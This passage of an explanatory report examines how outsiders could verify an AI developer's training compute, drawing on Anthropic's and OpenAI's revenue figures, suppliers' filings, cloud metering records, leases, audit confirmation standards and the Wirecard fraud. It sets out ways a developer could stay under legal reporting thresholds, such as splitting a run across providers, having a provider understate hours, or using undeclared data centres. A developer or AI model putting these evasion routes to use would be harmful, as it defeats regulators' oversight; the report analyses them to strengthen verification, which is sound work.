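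($9 billion − $1 billion) ÷ ln(9) = $3.6 billion

Anthropic reported $4.6 billion, so this estimate is 21 percent too low. Part of the error comes from assuming constant growth, when sales grew faster early in the year. Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* gives run rates of $2 billion at the end of March and $3 billion at the end of May, and Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* gives nearly $4.5 billion in July. Assuming constant growth only between these dates raises the estimate for the year to $4.1 billion.

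| Quarter of 2025 | Estimated from run rates | Reported revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0.36 billion | $0.38 billion |
| Second | $0.69 billion | $0.79 billion |
| Third | $1.20 billion | $1.38 billion |
| Fourth | $1.84 billion | $2.04 billion |
| Whole year | $4.09 billion | $4.59 billion |

The reported fourth-quarter figure is the year's revenue minus revenue for the first nine months, which ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives as $2.545 billion.

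Sources disagree about some of the run rates. Big Technology gives $1.4 billion for March, and The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives $4 billion for July. Using both lower figures reduces the estimate for the year to $3.8 billion.

The estimates in the table are too low in every quarter, which suggests a common cause. Multiplying one month's revenue by 12 gives the annual rate of sales around the middle of that month. These run rates imply that sales were growing by 15 to 26 percent a month, so the rate would be noticeably higher by the end of the month. Moving each run rate back by half a month raises the estimate to $4.4 billion, 3 percent below the audited revenue, and rounding could explain the rest. This is only a guess about Anthropic's method, but it is a simpler explanation than missing revenue.

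The 2026 figures also agree. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, or $46 billion annualized, and in May the company announced a run rate above $47 billion. The match is partly luck, because sales were rising so fast that a run rate from the start or end of the quarter would have been very different. In early April it had only just passed $30 billion.

A stricter test is to predict the quarter's revenue from the two announcements. If the run rate was $30 billion on 1 April, grew steadily to $47 billion by mid-May and kept growing at the same rate, revenue would be $12.2 billion. If it reached $47 billion only at the end of May, revenue would be $10.7 billion. The reported figure is between these two estimates.

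This is good evidence that Anthropic didn't base its run rates on a few exceptional days or on sales that never became revenue. But the range of dates makes the test too imprecise to catch smaller errors, such as a run rate that was 5 percent too high. The test also can't show whether Anthropic should report gross or net revenue. If both the run rates and the accounts include the cloud companies' share of sales, they will agree whichever method is better.

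The comparison also lacks an independent record. Run rates and reported revenue presumably both come from Anthropic's own billing systems, so a mistake in those systems could affect both. Auditors have examined the 2025 accounts, but not yet the 2026 accounts. Statements from Amazon, Google and Anthropic's payment processors would be a better check.

Outsiders knew Anthropic's total revenue quite accurately before the filing. Fortune (2026) reported in August, from investor documents, that first-quarter revenue was $4.73 billion, the same figure as in the prospectus. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which tried to reconstruct the accounts from company announcements and press reports, gave $4.8 billion, within 2 percent of that figure. In late October, Understanding AI put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, about 1 percent below the figure Anthropic published days later. None of these figures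 required a payment processor's records, but all seem to have relied on numbers that originally came from Anthropic.

Even with accurate data, a checker has to know which "annual" revenue a claim refers to. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion for the last full calendar year, $35.3 billion for the previous 12 months, and $67.8 billion if third-quarter revenue is multiplied by four. The three American state laws use revenue for the last full calendar year.

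### Suppliers' filings

Listed companies have to disclose some of their largest contracts and customers, so part of a developer's compute bill may appear in a supplier's accounts. SpaceX disclosed one of Anthropic's contracts in its prospectus months before Anthropic published its own prospectus. Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. If Anthropic paid the full amount throughout the third quarter, this contract accounted for 38 percent of its compute and infrastructure expense that quarter.

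Anthropic's October filing gives a much larger figure for its payments to SpaceX's AI business, about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity in December. The two filings needn't conflict, since Anthropic may have ordered more computing in the meantime. But a checker who relied on SpaceX's prospectus would underestimate the December bill by 60 percent. SpaceX has since reported its first profit as a public company, which *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) attributes to its AI business. The profit is consistent with large payments from Anthropic, but it can't be used to work out how much any one customer paid.

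Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* collects other traces of Anthropic in suppliers' filings. TeraWulf, a data-centre company, disclosed a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky, which it will deliver in 2027 and 2028. Power limits how many chips can run at a site, so the lease helps bound Anthropic's future computing, but not its use so far. Amazon's latest quarterly report describes its investment in Anthropic and a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing. These entries show a close financial relationship, but a checker can't work out from them how many hours of computing Anthropic used.

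Some contracts don't appear in suppliers' filings. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic in a press release. The deal was reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors did not find it in any of CoreWeave's SEC filings. A supplier has to disclose what matters to its investors, and even a contract worth billions may not meet that standard. Someone checking a developer's claims therefore can't treat the absence of a contract from a supplier's filings as evidence that the developer had no other source of computing.

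Filings by OpenAI's suppliers have similar gaps. CoreWeave's March 2025 prospectus attributed 62 percent of its 2024 revenue to Microsoft. Microsoft may have used some of that capacity for OpenAI, but the revenue figure doesn't show how much. Microsoft also reported that its investment in OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025, which is evidence about OpenAI's losses rather than its use of Azure. Oracle, another supplier, publishes its total contracted revenue, which combines OpenAI's purchases with those of other customers.

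### No training figure for a named model

None of these disclosures gives the training compute of a named model. The OpenAI leak covers inference, and the suppliers' filings cover contracts. Anthropic's accounts come closest because they include the cost of training, but they combine it with the costs of research, internal use and serving customers.

The total is too large to be much help in checking a claim about a single model's compute. At $3 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP costs about $210 million to reach. The $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware assigns to training, research and internal use would therefore buy about 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP, enough to train 28 models at the threshold or one model at 28 times the threshold.

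Even this total is very rough, because Anthropic used several kinds of chip. Its prospectus names Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, but doesn't give the share of each. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates that spending grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The number of operations probably grew faster than spending if newer chips did more arithmetic per dollar, but the accounts don't show by how much.

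Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. To estimate either model's training compute, a checker would need the accelerator-hours for each type of chip, the utilization, and Anthropic's own record of which hours went into which model.

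## Computing that the records miss or overstate

Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres, so no outside cloud company bills them for much of that work. Anthropic has started to move in the same direction, from renting cloud services towards dedicated data centres and directly leased chips, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which draws on a confidential draft of the company's prospectus. Payments can also mislead when a developer rents, because it may use machines without paying cash for them or pay for machines it doesn't use.

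### Data centres that the developer owns

If the imagined developer had bought its 20,000 chips instead of renting them, its own systems would probably log how its teams used the chips, but nobody outside the company would have a metering record. Outsiders would still have records of what it had to buy.

| Record | Who holds it | What it bounds | Why the bound is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchase | Chip maker, server builder or reseller | The number of chips from that seller | It doesn't show when the chips started work or how long they ran |
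| Equipment lease | Leasing company and its lenders | The number of leased chips, for the length of the lease | The developer may own or rent others |
| Construction loan | Bank or other lender | The size of the site and roughly when it could open | The building may stand half empty |
| Electricity bill | Utility | The energy the site took from the grid | It doesn't show which machines used the energy |

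A chip purchase gives the most direct limit on how much computing a developer can do. If each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, 20,000 chips can perform at most 6.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, or 2.5 × 10^26 at 40 percent utilization. Both figures are above the American threshold of 10^26, so the purchase alone couldn't show whether the developer had trained a model that crossed it. The limit also rises with every year the chips stay in service.

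Purchase records are also scattered. Avellar and Grunewald explain that some customers buy from Nvidia, others from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others from resellers, many of them small. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has records of chips that companies send abroad, but these show cumulative shipments, not which chips are at a site now. Google designs its own accelerators, so a checker would need records from the companies that manufacture them.

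An electricity bill tracks use more closely. Suppose each chip, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. The 20,000 chips would use about 20 million kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month, and a checker who knew the 1.4 figure could work back to 14.4 million accelerator-hours. To get a firm upper limit, the checker would have to assume the lowest plausible draw. At 1 kilowatt, the same bill would give a limit of 20 million hours, about 40 percent more than the chips actually ran. The utility's bill also leaves out any fuel a site buys for its own gas turbines.

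Construction loans are the least informative records of computing use. If a building costs $14,000 for each chip it can hold, a $1 billion loan pays for enough space and power for about 71,000 chips. If the loan also has to cover the chips and servers, at another $40,000 per chip, it pays for about 18,500. A checker who doesn't know what the loan covers could be wrong by a factor of about four.

Leases are becoming more important. Augment mentions a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that would stay off Anthropic's balance sheet, though the leasing company and its lenders would have records of it. *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, a UA.News article relaying a Fortune report, describes a plan in which partners provide buildings, power and daily operations while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Payments under one five-year lease total $125.2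 billion before interest. A company that charges a fixed rent doesn't need to meter hours for billing, so its records may show the most computing Anthropic could have done but not how much it did.

The owner of a chip may also rent it to a competitor. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion through 2029 for computing on SpaceX's Nvidia chips, according to UA.News. SpaceX's AI business, the former xAI, develops the Grok models. A checker who assumed that SpaceX used all of its chips for Grok would overestimate Grok's computing and underestimate Claude's.

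Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company's own data-centre division as to an outside provider, so a developer couldn't avoid them by calling its use internal. For in-house divisions, they also suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections, because such a division has little reason to contradict its parent company.

### Credits, free access and internal use

Cloud providers sometimes invest in a developer partly by giving it credits, which it can spend only on their services. The provider still meters the developer's use of its machines but deducts the cost from the credit balance, so no money passes through a bank.

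Suppose the imagined developer's 50 million rented hours cost $100 million and credits covered $70 million. A checker with only the bank's records would see $30 million in payments, calculate 15 million hours at $2 each, and estimate 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 7.2 × 10^25. The metering record would give the right number of hours however the developer paid. This matters for OpenAI because Microsoft's credits reportedly covered much of OpenAI's training costs on Azure.

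An announcement of credits can overstate how much computing a developer used. Some credits may expire before the developer spends them, and the number of hours they buy depends on the price. At the negotiated price of $2 an hour, $70 million in credits buys 35 million hours, but if the provider values credits at its list price of $3, the same amount buys only about 23 million.

A supplier's cash investment in its customer can also hide part of a purchase if the two companies pay only the difference between the investment and the bill. Reuters reports that AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply computing that will probably cost more than $20 billion. Normally a checker would see both payments. But if the companies offset a $5 billion investment against a $20 billion computing bill, bank records would show only a $15 billion payment.

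Free use shows up in a developer's computing bills but not in its sales records. Tom's Hardware estimates that free users may have accounted for as much as 21 percent of Anthropic's cost of serving the public in the first half of 2026, about twice the share a year earlier.

Internal use is harder to measure. According to Mint, Anthropic's prospectus states that Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September. Employees don't buy tokens from their employer, so payment processors have no record of this kind of use. A developer could therefore run its model on a very large scale before selling any access to it, without that use appearing in payment records.

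### Payments for computing that nobody uses

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute budget" for the computing a customer could do with the machines it has rented. The customer can use this budget for one large training run, many small ones or inference, or leave some of it unused. A provider charges the same for reserved machines in each case.

Some contracts, known as take-or-pay, require the customer to pay even if it never asks for the machines. In the draft prospectus that Reuters saw, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing with six partners over a decade. About 80 percent of this was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

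| Partner | Amount | Can Anthropic avoid paying? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Largely not, except after a default |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | No, it must pay for any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | No, on similar terms |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion, November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and doesn't remedy it |
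| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion through 2029 | Largely yes, with 90 days' notice |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Reuters gives no terms |

The first four amounts add up to $413.7 billion, which is 80 percent of the total.

Google's contract with Anthropic averages $1.26 billion a month. If that amount were due every month and Anthropic used only $900 million worth of computing one month, Google would still receive $1.26 billion. A checker who converted the whole payment into accelerator-hours would overestimate the use by 40 percent. Google's metering record would show the lower figure, and its invoice might list the shortfall separately.

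A buyer with a take-or-pay contract may still use all the chips it pays for. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had, so it probably has little to spare at present. That could change, because the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and has warned investors that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to support it. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, about one and a half times its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. If demand grows more slowly than Anthropic expects, its payments will become a worse guide to how much computing it uses.

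A deposit on future capacity can appear in payment records more than a year before the developer can use that capacity. A developer might pay in December 2026 for machines due in early 2028, and a late delivery would widen the gap.

Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments vary widely. UA.News gives $542 billion to $567 billion, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a MarketWatch estimate of $807 billion. Mint gives $900.9 billion, plus $150 billion to $175 billion in commitments without fixed dollar amounts. IBTimes UK warns that the estimates it compares cover different dates and combine commitments with different terms. Mint's figure is about 100 times what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. Such totals indicate how much computing the company may be able to use in the 2030s, but they are very weak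 evidence of how much it has used so far.

### When several providers share the work

Developers have ordinary reasons to use several providers, such as price, available capacity and avoiding dependence on one company. Anthropic has built software that distributes its work across chips from different suppliers, according to UA.News. Even a dominant supplier may see only part of a developer's computing. Cape Fear Advisors, using accounts that Zitron obtained, calculates that Microsoft received about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025. If the rest also went to computing, Microsoft's records would have missed nearly a fifth of that spending.

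A developer that wants to stay below a reporting threshold can split its computing among several providers. Heim and colleagues compare this with "structuring" in finance, where someone breaks up a large transaction so that no part of it triggers a report. If three providers each supply 4 × 10^25 FLOP for the same model, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, but no provider sees the customer exceed a threshold of 10^26.

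Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total, and the rate would reveal some of these cases. A run of 10^26 operations over 90 days requires an average of 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and a regulator could ask providers to report any customer that reached that rate. A developer that moved to a second provider halfway through the run would then appear in both providers' reports, although each total would be only 5 × 10^25 operations.

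The reporting rate is less useful when the providers work at the same time, because each sees only part of the customer's total computing rate. A lower reporting rate would catch more of these cases but also cover more customers with nothing to hide. Training across distant sites is harder than training in one place, though Scher and Thiergart expect progress in distributed training to let many data centres act as one.

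Regulators have used a rate before. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, told owners to report any cluster that had a fast internal network and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. About 100,000 H100s reach that rate at their 16-bit peak. At 40 percent utilization, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in 29 days. Avellar and Grunewald note that total operations are the right measure for a threshold on training, whereas the rate suits a limit on how much capacity a customer may have at once.

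Heim and colleagues also argue that splitting a run is difficult if the threshold is slightly above what the largest existing models used. The next generation of models typically needs ten times as much computing, so a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each below the threshold, and few companies can supply computing on that scale. This is a good argument for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, but a developer whose model needs only 1.2 × 10^26 could stay below the American threshold by splitting the run evenly between two providers. The number of suppliers has probably grown since 2024 too. Mint lists eight companies with large Anthropic contracts, though some sell or lease equipment rather than run a cloud.

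A provider can fairly easily add up a customer's computing across several accounts if it knows they belong to the same owner. Know-your-customer checks therefore matter for the compute total as well as for the name on the account. If a customer splits its computing across providers, they would have to compare records to find the total.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a platform for this, modelled on section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act. That section lets US financial institutions tell one another about customers who may be laundering money or financing terrorism, and protects them from liability if they follow its rules. On the proposed platform, the three providers in the example above could each report 4 × 10^25 FLOP for the same customer, and someone could add the figures together.

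The analogy is limited because banks take part voluntarily and share information about activity that looks suspicious, but a customer's use of 4 × 10^25 FLOP looks suspicious only after someone has added up the total. Cloud providers would need to report all their large customers routinely, with a common way to identify each one, and mark resold capacity so that nobody counts the same hours twice. Heim and colleagues add that sharing customer details could raise antitrust problems because providers compete. The platform would still miss providers that didn't join and data centres that developers own.

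### Accounting for all of a cluster's time

Even if every known provider shared its records, a developer could have used machines that those records do not cover. Metering records can establish that a developer had, for example, at least 50 million accelerator-hours, and further records can raise that minimum, but they cannot establish a maximum. One provider's records may therefore be enough to support a claim that a model took more than 10^26 FLOP, whereas a claim that it took less depends on accounting for every machine the developer could have used.

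In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide this problem into showing that known clusters ran no large undeclared workloads and showing that no hidden clusters exist. They call the first part "compute accounting", as Scher and Thiergart do, but "capacity reconciliation" is a clearer name for comparing all of a cluster's declared uses with the total computing it could have done.

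Suppose the imagined developer's cluster had 50 million accelerator-hours available. The developer declares 30 million hours for training, 12 million for serving customers, 5 million for experiments, and 2 million for repairs and idle time. That leaves 1 million hours unexplained. Even at peak speed, the chips could have performed only 3.6 × 10^24 operations in that time, about a third of the European threshold, so the gap is too small to hide a training run that the law covers.

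This works only if the declarations are accurate. If the declared training really took 20 million hours instead of 30 million, the other 10 million could have supplied up to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for something else. The developer could attribute the extra time to low utilization or recomputation.

Baker and colleagues therefore want independent evidence of what the chips did. Inspectors could repeat parts of the declared work on a separate cluster that both sides trust, and check that the results match. They could calculate how long the work should take and how much power it should draw, then compare this with readings from power sensors. They could also attach devices that intercept the data passing between chips. All of this requires physical access to the data centre, and much of it requires the developer's code and data, or a technology that can check them without revealing them. Payment records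 mainly help establish the starting figure, the number of chips and hours available.

Much of the equipment for such checks doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could evade the technical methods until there is substantial progress. Their working paper is based on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, not on trials. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that rival states both trust "a tall order".

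*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the checks into the hardware by sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors its work. A group of these chips could be used together to prove that nobody had trained a model above a given size on them, without revealing the exact total. This would be much stronger evidence than a bill, but it would cover only that group of chips. According to the paper, the design still has several technical problems to solve.

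### Looking for undeclared data centres

Finding a hidden cluster requires information from outside the developer's declarations. Baker and colleagues suggest satellite images, inspections, reports from companies that supply data centres, and intelligence work. They also list financial audits among several less robust additions to their main methods. An auditor might notice payments to a builder, an electricity company or an unknown landlord, but would miss them if the money came from a company or bank account outside the audit.

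Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, which they think may be hard to detect. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites, install cameras, and make sure none left unnoticed. If they also knew how many chips the manufacturers had made, they could look for the missing ones.

Checks may also have to cover fairly small sites, because a developer could train one model across several of them. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium amount of computing. If these were H100s and ran for a year at 40 percent utilization, they would perform about 6 × 10^25 operations. Two such sites together could train a model above the American threshold.

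Paper records are not enough for tracking chips. Avellar and Grunewald warn that companies can forge shipping documents or hide behind complicated ownership structures. Inspectors can be fooled too. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, allegedly using dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check serial numbers and also test whether the equipment works.

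Most of these methods are meant for agreements between rival states. A regulator checking a company in its own country has an easier task because it can demand records from suppliers and question employees. To conceal 20,000 chips, at $40,000 each including servers, a listed company would have to hide $800 million from its auditors and investors. A state could pay for the same chips from a secret budget and power them through its own utility.

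## Whether the record holder is independent and the record reliable

A cloud bill can serve as a check on a developer only if the provider is honest and its systems are accurate. Suppose the imagined developer wants its 14.4 million accelerator-hours for June to look like 7.2 million, so that its model appears to fall below a legal threshold. The developer can't alter the provider's meter, but it could ask the provider to report the lower figure. A checker then has to ask whether the provider would gain from the false figure, whether it could change the record, and whether anyone would notice.

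### What a provider stands to gain

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing. Anthropic also describes them in its prospectus as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. That article is also the source of most of the Anthropic figures in the table below. Rijo reports that Anthropic raised its commitment to Google from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion a week after the first filing. Figures for Microsoft's investments are from tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*, and those for OpenAI's contribution to Microsoft's revenue are from Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026).

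| Provider and developer | Provider's investment | What the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | About $18 billion, and up to $15 billion more on certain conditions | At least $110 billion through 2036 |
| Google and Anthropic | About $23 billion, and $20 billion more tied to performance targets | At least $121.3 billion through 2033 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 | $44.9 billion |
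| Microsoft and OpenAI | A stake worth about $135 billion in November 2025 | $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026 |

The investments are now worth far more than they cost. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September. A 5 percent rise in that value would gain Amazon $11.9 billion. Anthropic's minimum purchases from Amazon average only $11 billion a year, and Amazon has to spend part of that on chips and electricity. If investors believed a false figure that made Anthropic look more successful, the figure could therefore be worth more to Amazon than a year of Anthropic's business. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon recorded $12.3 billion of gains in the first quarter of 2026 because a funding round had raised Anthropic's valuation.

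After Anthropic's share sale in November, Amazon held 14.7 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google held 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. These are non-voting shares, a class that Anthropic says is held mainly by "strategic business partners." The two companies can't use them to outvote Anthropic's management, but they gain when the share price rises.

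Some suppliers would find it much harder than others to refuse an AI developer a favour. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments as a share of each supplier's revenue: 1.5 percent for Amazon, 2.1 percent for Microsoft, 4.1 percent for Google's parent, Alphabet, 39 percent for the internet company Akamai and 63 percent for SpaceX. Nscale, which builds AI data centres, has a contract whose yearly value is about 23 times its annual revenue. Losing Anthropic as a customer would barely affect Amazon's sales, but Nscale might not survive it. OpenAI already provides about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue, so Microsoft depends on OpenAI more than any of the three large cloud companies depends on Anthropic.

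Competition gives the same companies the opposite motive. Google could overstate how much computing Anthropic uses so that a rival to its Gemini models faces stricter rules, though this might also lower the value of its own Anthropic shares. A checker can't easily tell which motive is stronger. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its dependence on a few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that competition authorities in the United States and Britain were examining such partnerships.

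As resellers, the cloud companies gain from real sales but not from invented ones. Business Standard cites a Reuters estimate that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales they handled in 2025. If Amazon invented a $100 sale, it would have to report the revenue and send Anthropic about $84 without receiving any money from a customer. It could recover the $84 only through another arrangement, such as an inflated computing bill. That possibility is one reason to look closely at deals in which a provider invests in a developer that then buys the provider's services.

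Microsoft has a direct interest in preventing OpenAI from understating its revenue, because OpenAI owes it a share. Under an agreement the companies amended in April 2026, OpenAI will keep paying through 2030, but Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own sales, according to WAM's *Microsoft, OpenAI rewrite partnership* (2026). If the rate is still 20 percent, hiding $1 billion of revenue would cost Microsoft $200 million. Overstating revenue by $1 billion would cost OpenAI the same amount, unless it reported a lower figure to Microsoft than to the public. A checker who saw the payments could detect that discrepancy, and would no longer have to adjust for money Microsoft owed in return.

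### Correct revenue and false hours

Cloud providers have strong reasons to keep their sales figures accurate. A listed company that invents revenue can face securities fraud charges, and one that hides revenue may also be evading tax. Auditors examine the provider's sales, and customers check their bills for hours they didn't receive.

These incentives do more to keep the amount billed accurate than the number of hours. If the provider billed June as 7.2 million hours at $4 instead of 14.4 million at $2, its revenue, its taxes and the developer's payment would stay the same. The developer wouldn't complain, because it would have asked for the change. An auditor might ask about the unusual price, but would mainly be checking the revenue, which would be correct.

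The provider measures usage itself, so it could change the hours it records. To do this convincingly, it would probably also have to change the logs its engineers use for maintenance and planning, and several employees would have to keep quiet. A large provider would be taking a serious legal risk to help one customer.

A provider seems more likely to be lenient with a developer than to forge records. A provider required to report large training runs could accept the developer's description of its work as inference without checking, or fail to ask whether two accounts had the same owner. It could do either without making a false entry in its records.

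### Comparing both sides of a contract

Someone who has both companies' accounts of a deal may notice when they disagree. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's public filings with those of its suppliers, investors and landlords. It found 18 relationships, but both sides named each other in only four. Only Anthropic named the partner in eight, only the partner named Anthropic in four, and neither named the other in two. For example, Akamai's filings name Anthropic as the customer in a contract worth about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai. Alphabet refers only to "a private company", and SpaceX's quarterly report refers only to "Customer B".

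Both sides can honestly publish different figures for the same item. Amazon holds Anthropic notes, which are loans it can convert into shares. It valued them at $146.2 billion on 30 September, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors expects some gap because the two companies measure value from different positions, but it found no explanation for one this large. A checker should therefore compare hours, dates and dollars paid where possible, because both sides can count them without estimating a market value.

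### How auditors use outside evidence

Financial auditors regularly have to decide how far to trust a client's bank, customers and suppliers. One of their main methods is confirmation, which means asking one of these parties to confirm a balance or transaction in writing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for confirmation in audits of American listed companies in *AS 2310*. Many other countries use the international standard ISA 505, and IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 505* (2018) is the Irish version.

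Both standards require the auditor to control the exchange. Under the American standard, the auditor must select the items, send the request directly to the outside party and receive the reply directly. If the reply goes to the client instead, the auditor has to ask for a new one. Warning signs of a tampered reply include an unexpected return address, a missing signature and no trace of the original request. A confirmation has to be in writing, so a telephone call isn't enough.

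An auditor could ask the provider to confirm that the developer's June bill was $30 million, or leave the amount blank for the provider to fill in. The blank form is usually better evidence, because an employee has to look up the amount instead of just approving it, but fewer people reply to it. The auditor can also ask the provider to reply only if the figure is wrong. The American board doesn't accept such requests as sufficient evidence on their own, since a recipient who doesn't reply may never have read the letter.

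The auditor must also consider whether the outside party is biased or has a reason to mislead. A checker who followed this rule could still use Amazon's records of Anthropic's computing, but would have to take Amazon's investment in Anthropic into account. If nobody suitable can confirm an item, the auditor turns to other evidence, such as signed contracts and later payments. The standard also forbids auditors to send confirmation requests through an intermediary whose security controls the client can override, for instance because the client owns it.

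If a client refuses to let the auditor contact a bank or supplier, ISA 505 requires the auditor to ask why, consider whether the refusal points to fraud, and look for other evidence. If the refusal is unreasonable, the auditor must tell the people who oversee the client's management and decide whether to qualify the audit opinion.

The American standard generally requires auditors to check cash and money owed by customers by obtaining confirmation from the outside party or consulting its records directly. It mentions debts to suppliers only as something an auditor could confirm. A cloud provider's auditor therefore has a clearer duty to check the developer's unpaid bill than the developer's own auditor does. However, both auditors check dollar amounts and would not necessarily ask about accelerator-hours.

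Auditors have often broken these rules. When the American board replaced its old standard, it said that inspectors kept finding problems with confirmations and that it had punished auditors for failures such as losing control of the confirmation process (Federal Register (2023)).

### The Wirecard case

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 because €1.9 billion of its reported cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably didn't exist. Wirecard claimed that a trustee held the money in accounts at two banks in the Philippines, so its auditor, EY, appeared to have evidence from outside the company.

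The money had supposedly been at a bank in Singapore before that. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had not asked the Singapore bank directly whether it held the money, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. In 2020, while auditing the 2019 accounts, EY found signs that the confirmations from the Philippines were false. Both Philippine banks said Wirecard was not their customer, and the Philippine central bank said none of the money had entered the country's financial system. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days. Prosecutors in Singapore later charged the director of a firm that had acted as trustee with falsifying letters about the balances.

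A direct request to the Singapore bank would probably have exposed the problem years earlier. Similarly, a checker who receives a cloud provider's usage file through the developer, a reseller or a consultant doesn't yet have confirmation from the provider.

### Checking a cloud bill step by step

To check the developer's June bill, the checker would first write to the provider's billing department at an address that didn't come from the developer. The letter would ask for the hours on each type of chip, the price, any credits, and every account belonging to the developer or its affiliates. It would also ask about side agreements, which both auditing standards suggest an auditor may want to confirm. If the developer had edited its copy of the invoice to show 7.2 million hours, the provider's answer of 14.4 million would expose the change. A direct request wouldn't help if the two companies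 had agreed to report the false figure.

The checker would then match the metering record with the invoice and the payment. The metered hours at $2 each and the $1.2 million of other services should add up to the $30 million that the provider's bank received on 2 August. If the provider reported only 7.2 million hours at $2, the total would be $15.6 million, which would not match the bank record. The provider could make the halved figure fit by claiming a price of $4, so the checker would need the signed contract and could compare the price with those charged in earlier months and to similar customers. If the developer had used credits, the checker would also need the provider's record of its credit balance.

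The June file may have 1.8 million rows, so the checker would test a sample of them. Tracing each sampled row of the bill to a machine can reveal hours that the provider invented, but not hours it left out, because those have no rows. To find omitted hours, the checker has to start with the data centre's equipment list and find out who was using each machine.

Suppose the provider listed 250 of the 2,500 machines as idle when the developer was using them. If the checker examined 30 machines at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry would be:

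1 − 0.9^30 = 96 percent

If only 25 machines had false entries, the chance of finding at least one would fall to 26 percent, and the checker would have to examine about 300 machines to raise it to 95 percent. This assumes the checker can tell from each examination whose work the machine was doing. The checker might learn that from maintenance logs, but the provider keeps those too.

Electricity use is harder to falsify because a separate company usually measures it. If the utility billed for 20 million kilowatt-hours, the normal monthly use of the developer's chips, but the provider reported only 7.2 million accelerator-hours, each chip would appear to have drawn 2.8 kilowatts, twice the expected amount. The mismatch could expose a false figure even if the provider and developer had agreed on it.

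The comparison is simplest when the developer has the whole site to itself. On a shared site, the provider could attribute the extra electricity to another customer, so the checker would need every customer's hours. Idle machines also use some power, and cooling needs change with the weather, so a gap of 5 percent might mean nothing, though an unexplained gap of 50 percent would be hard to dismiss.

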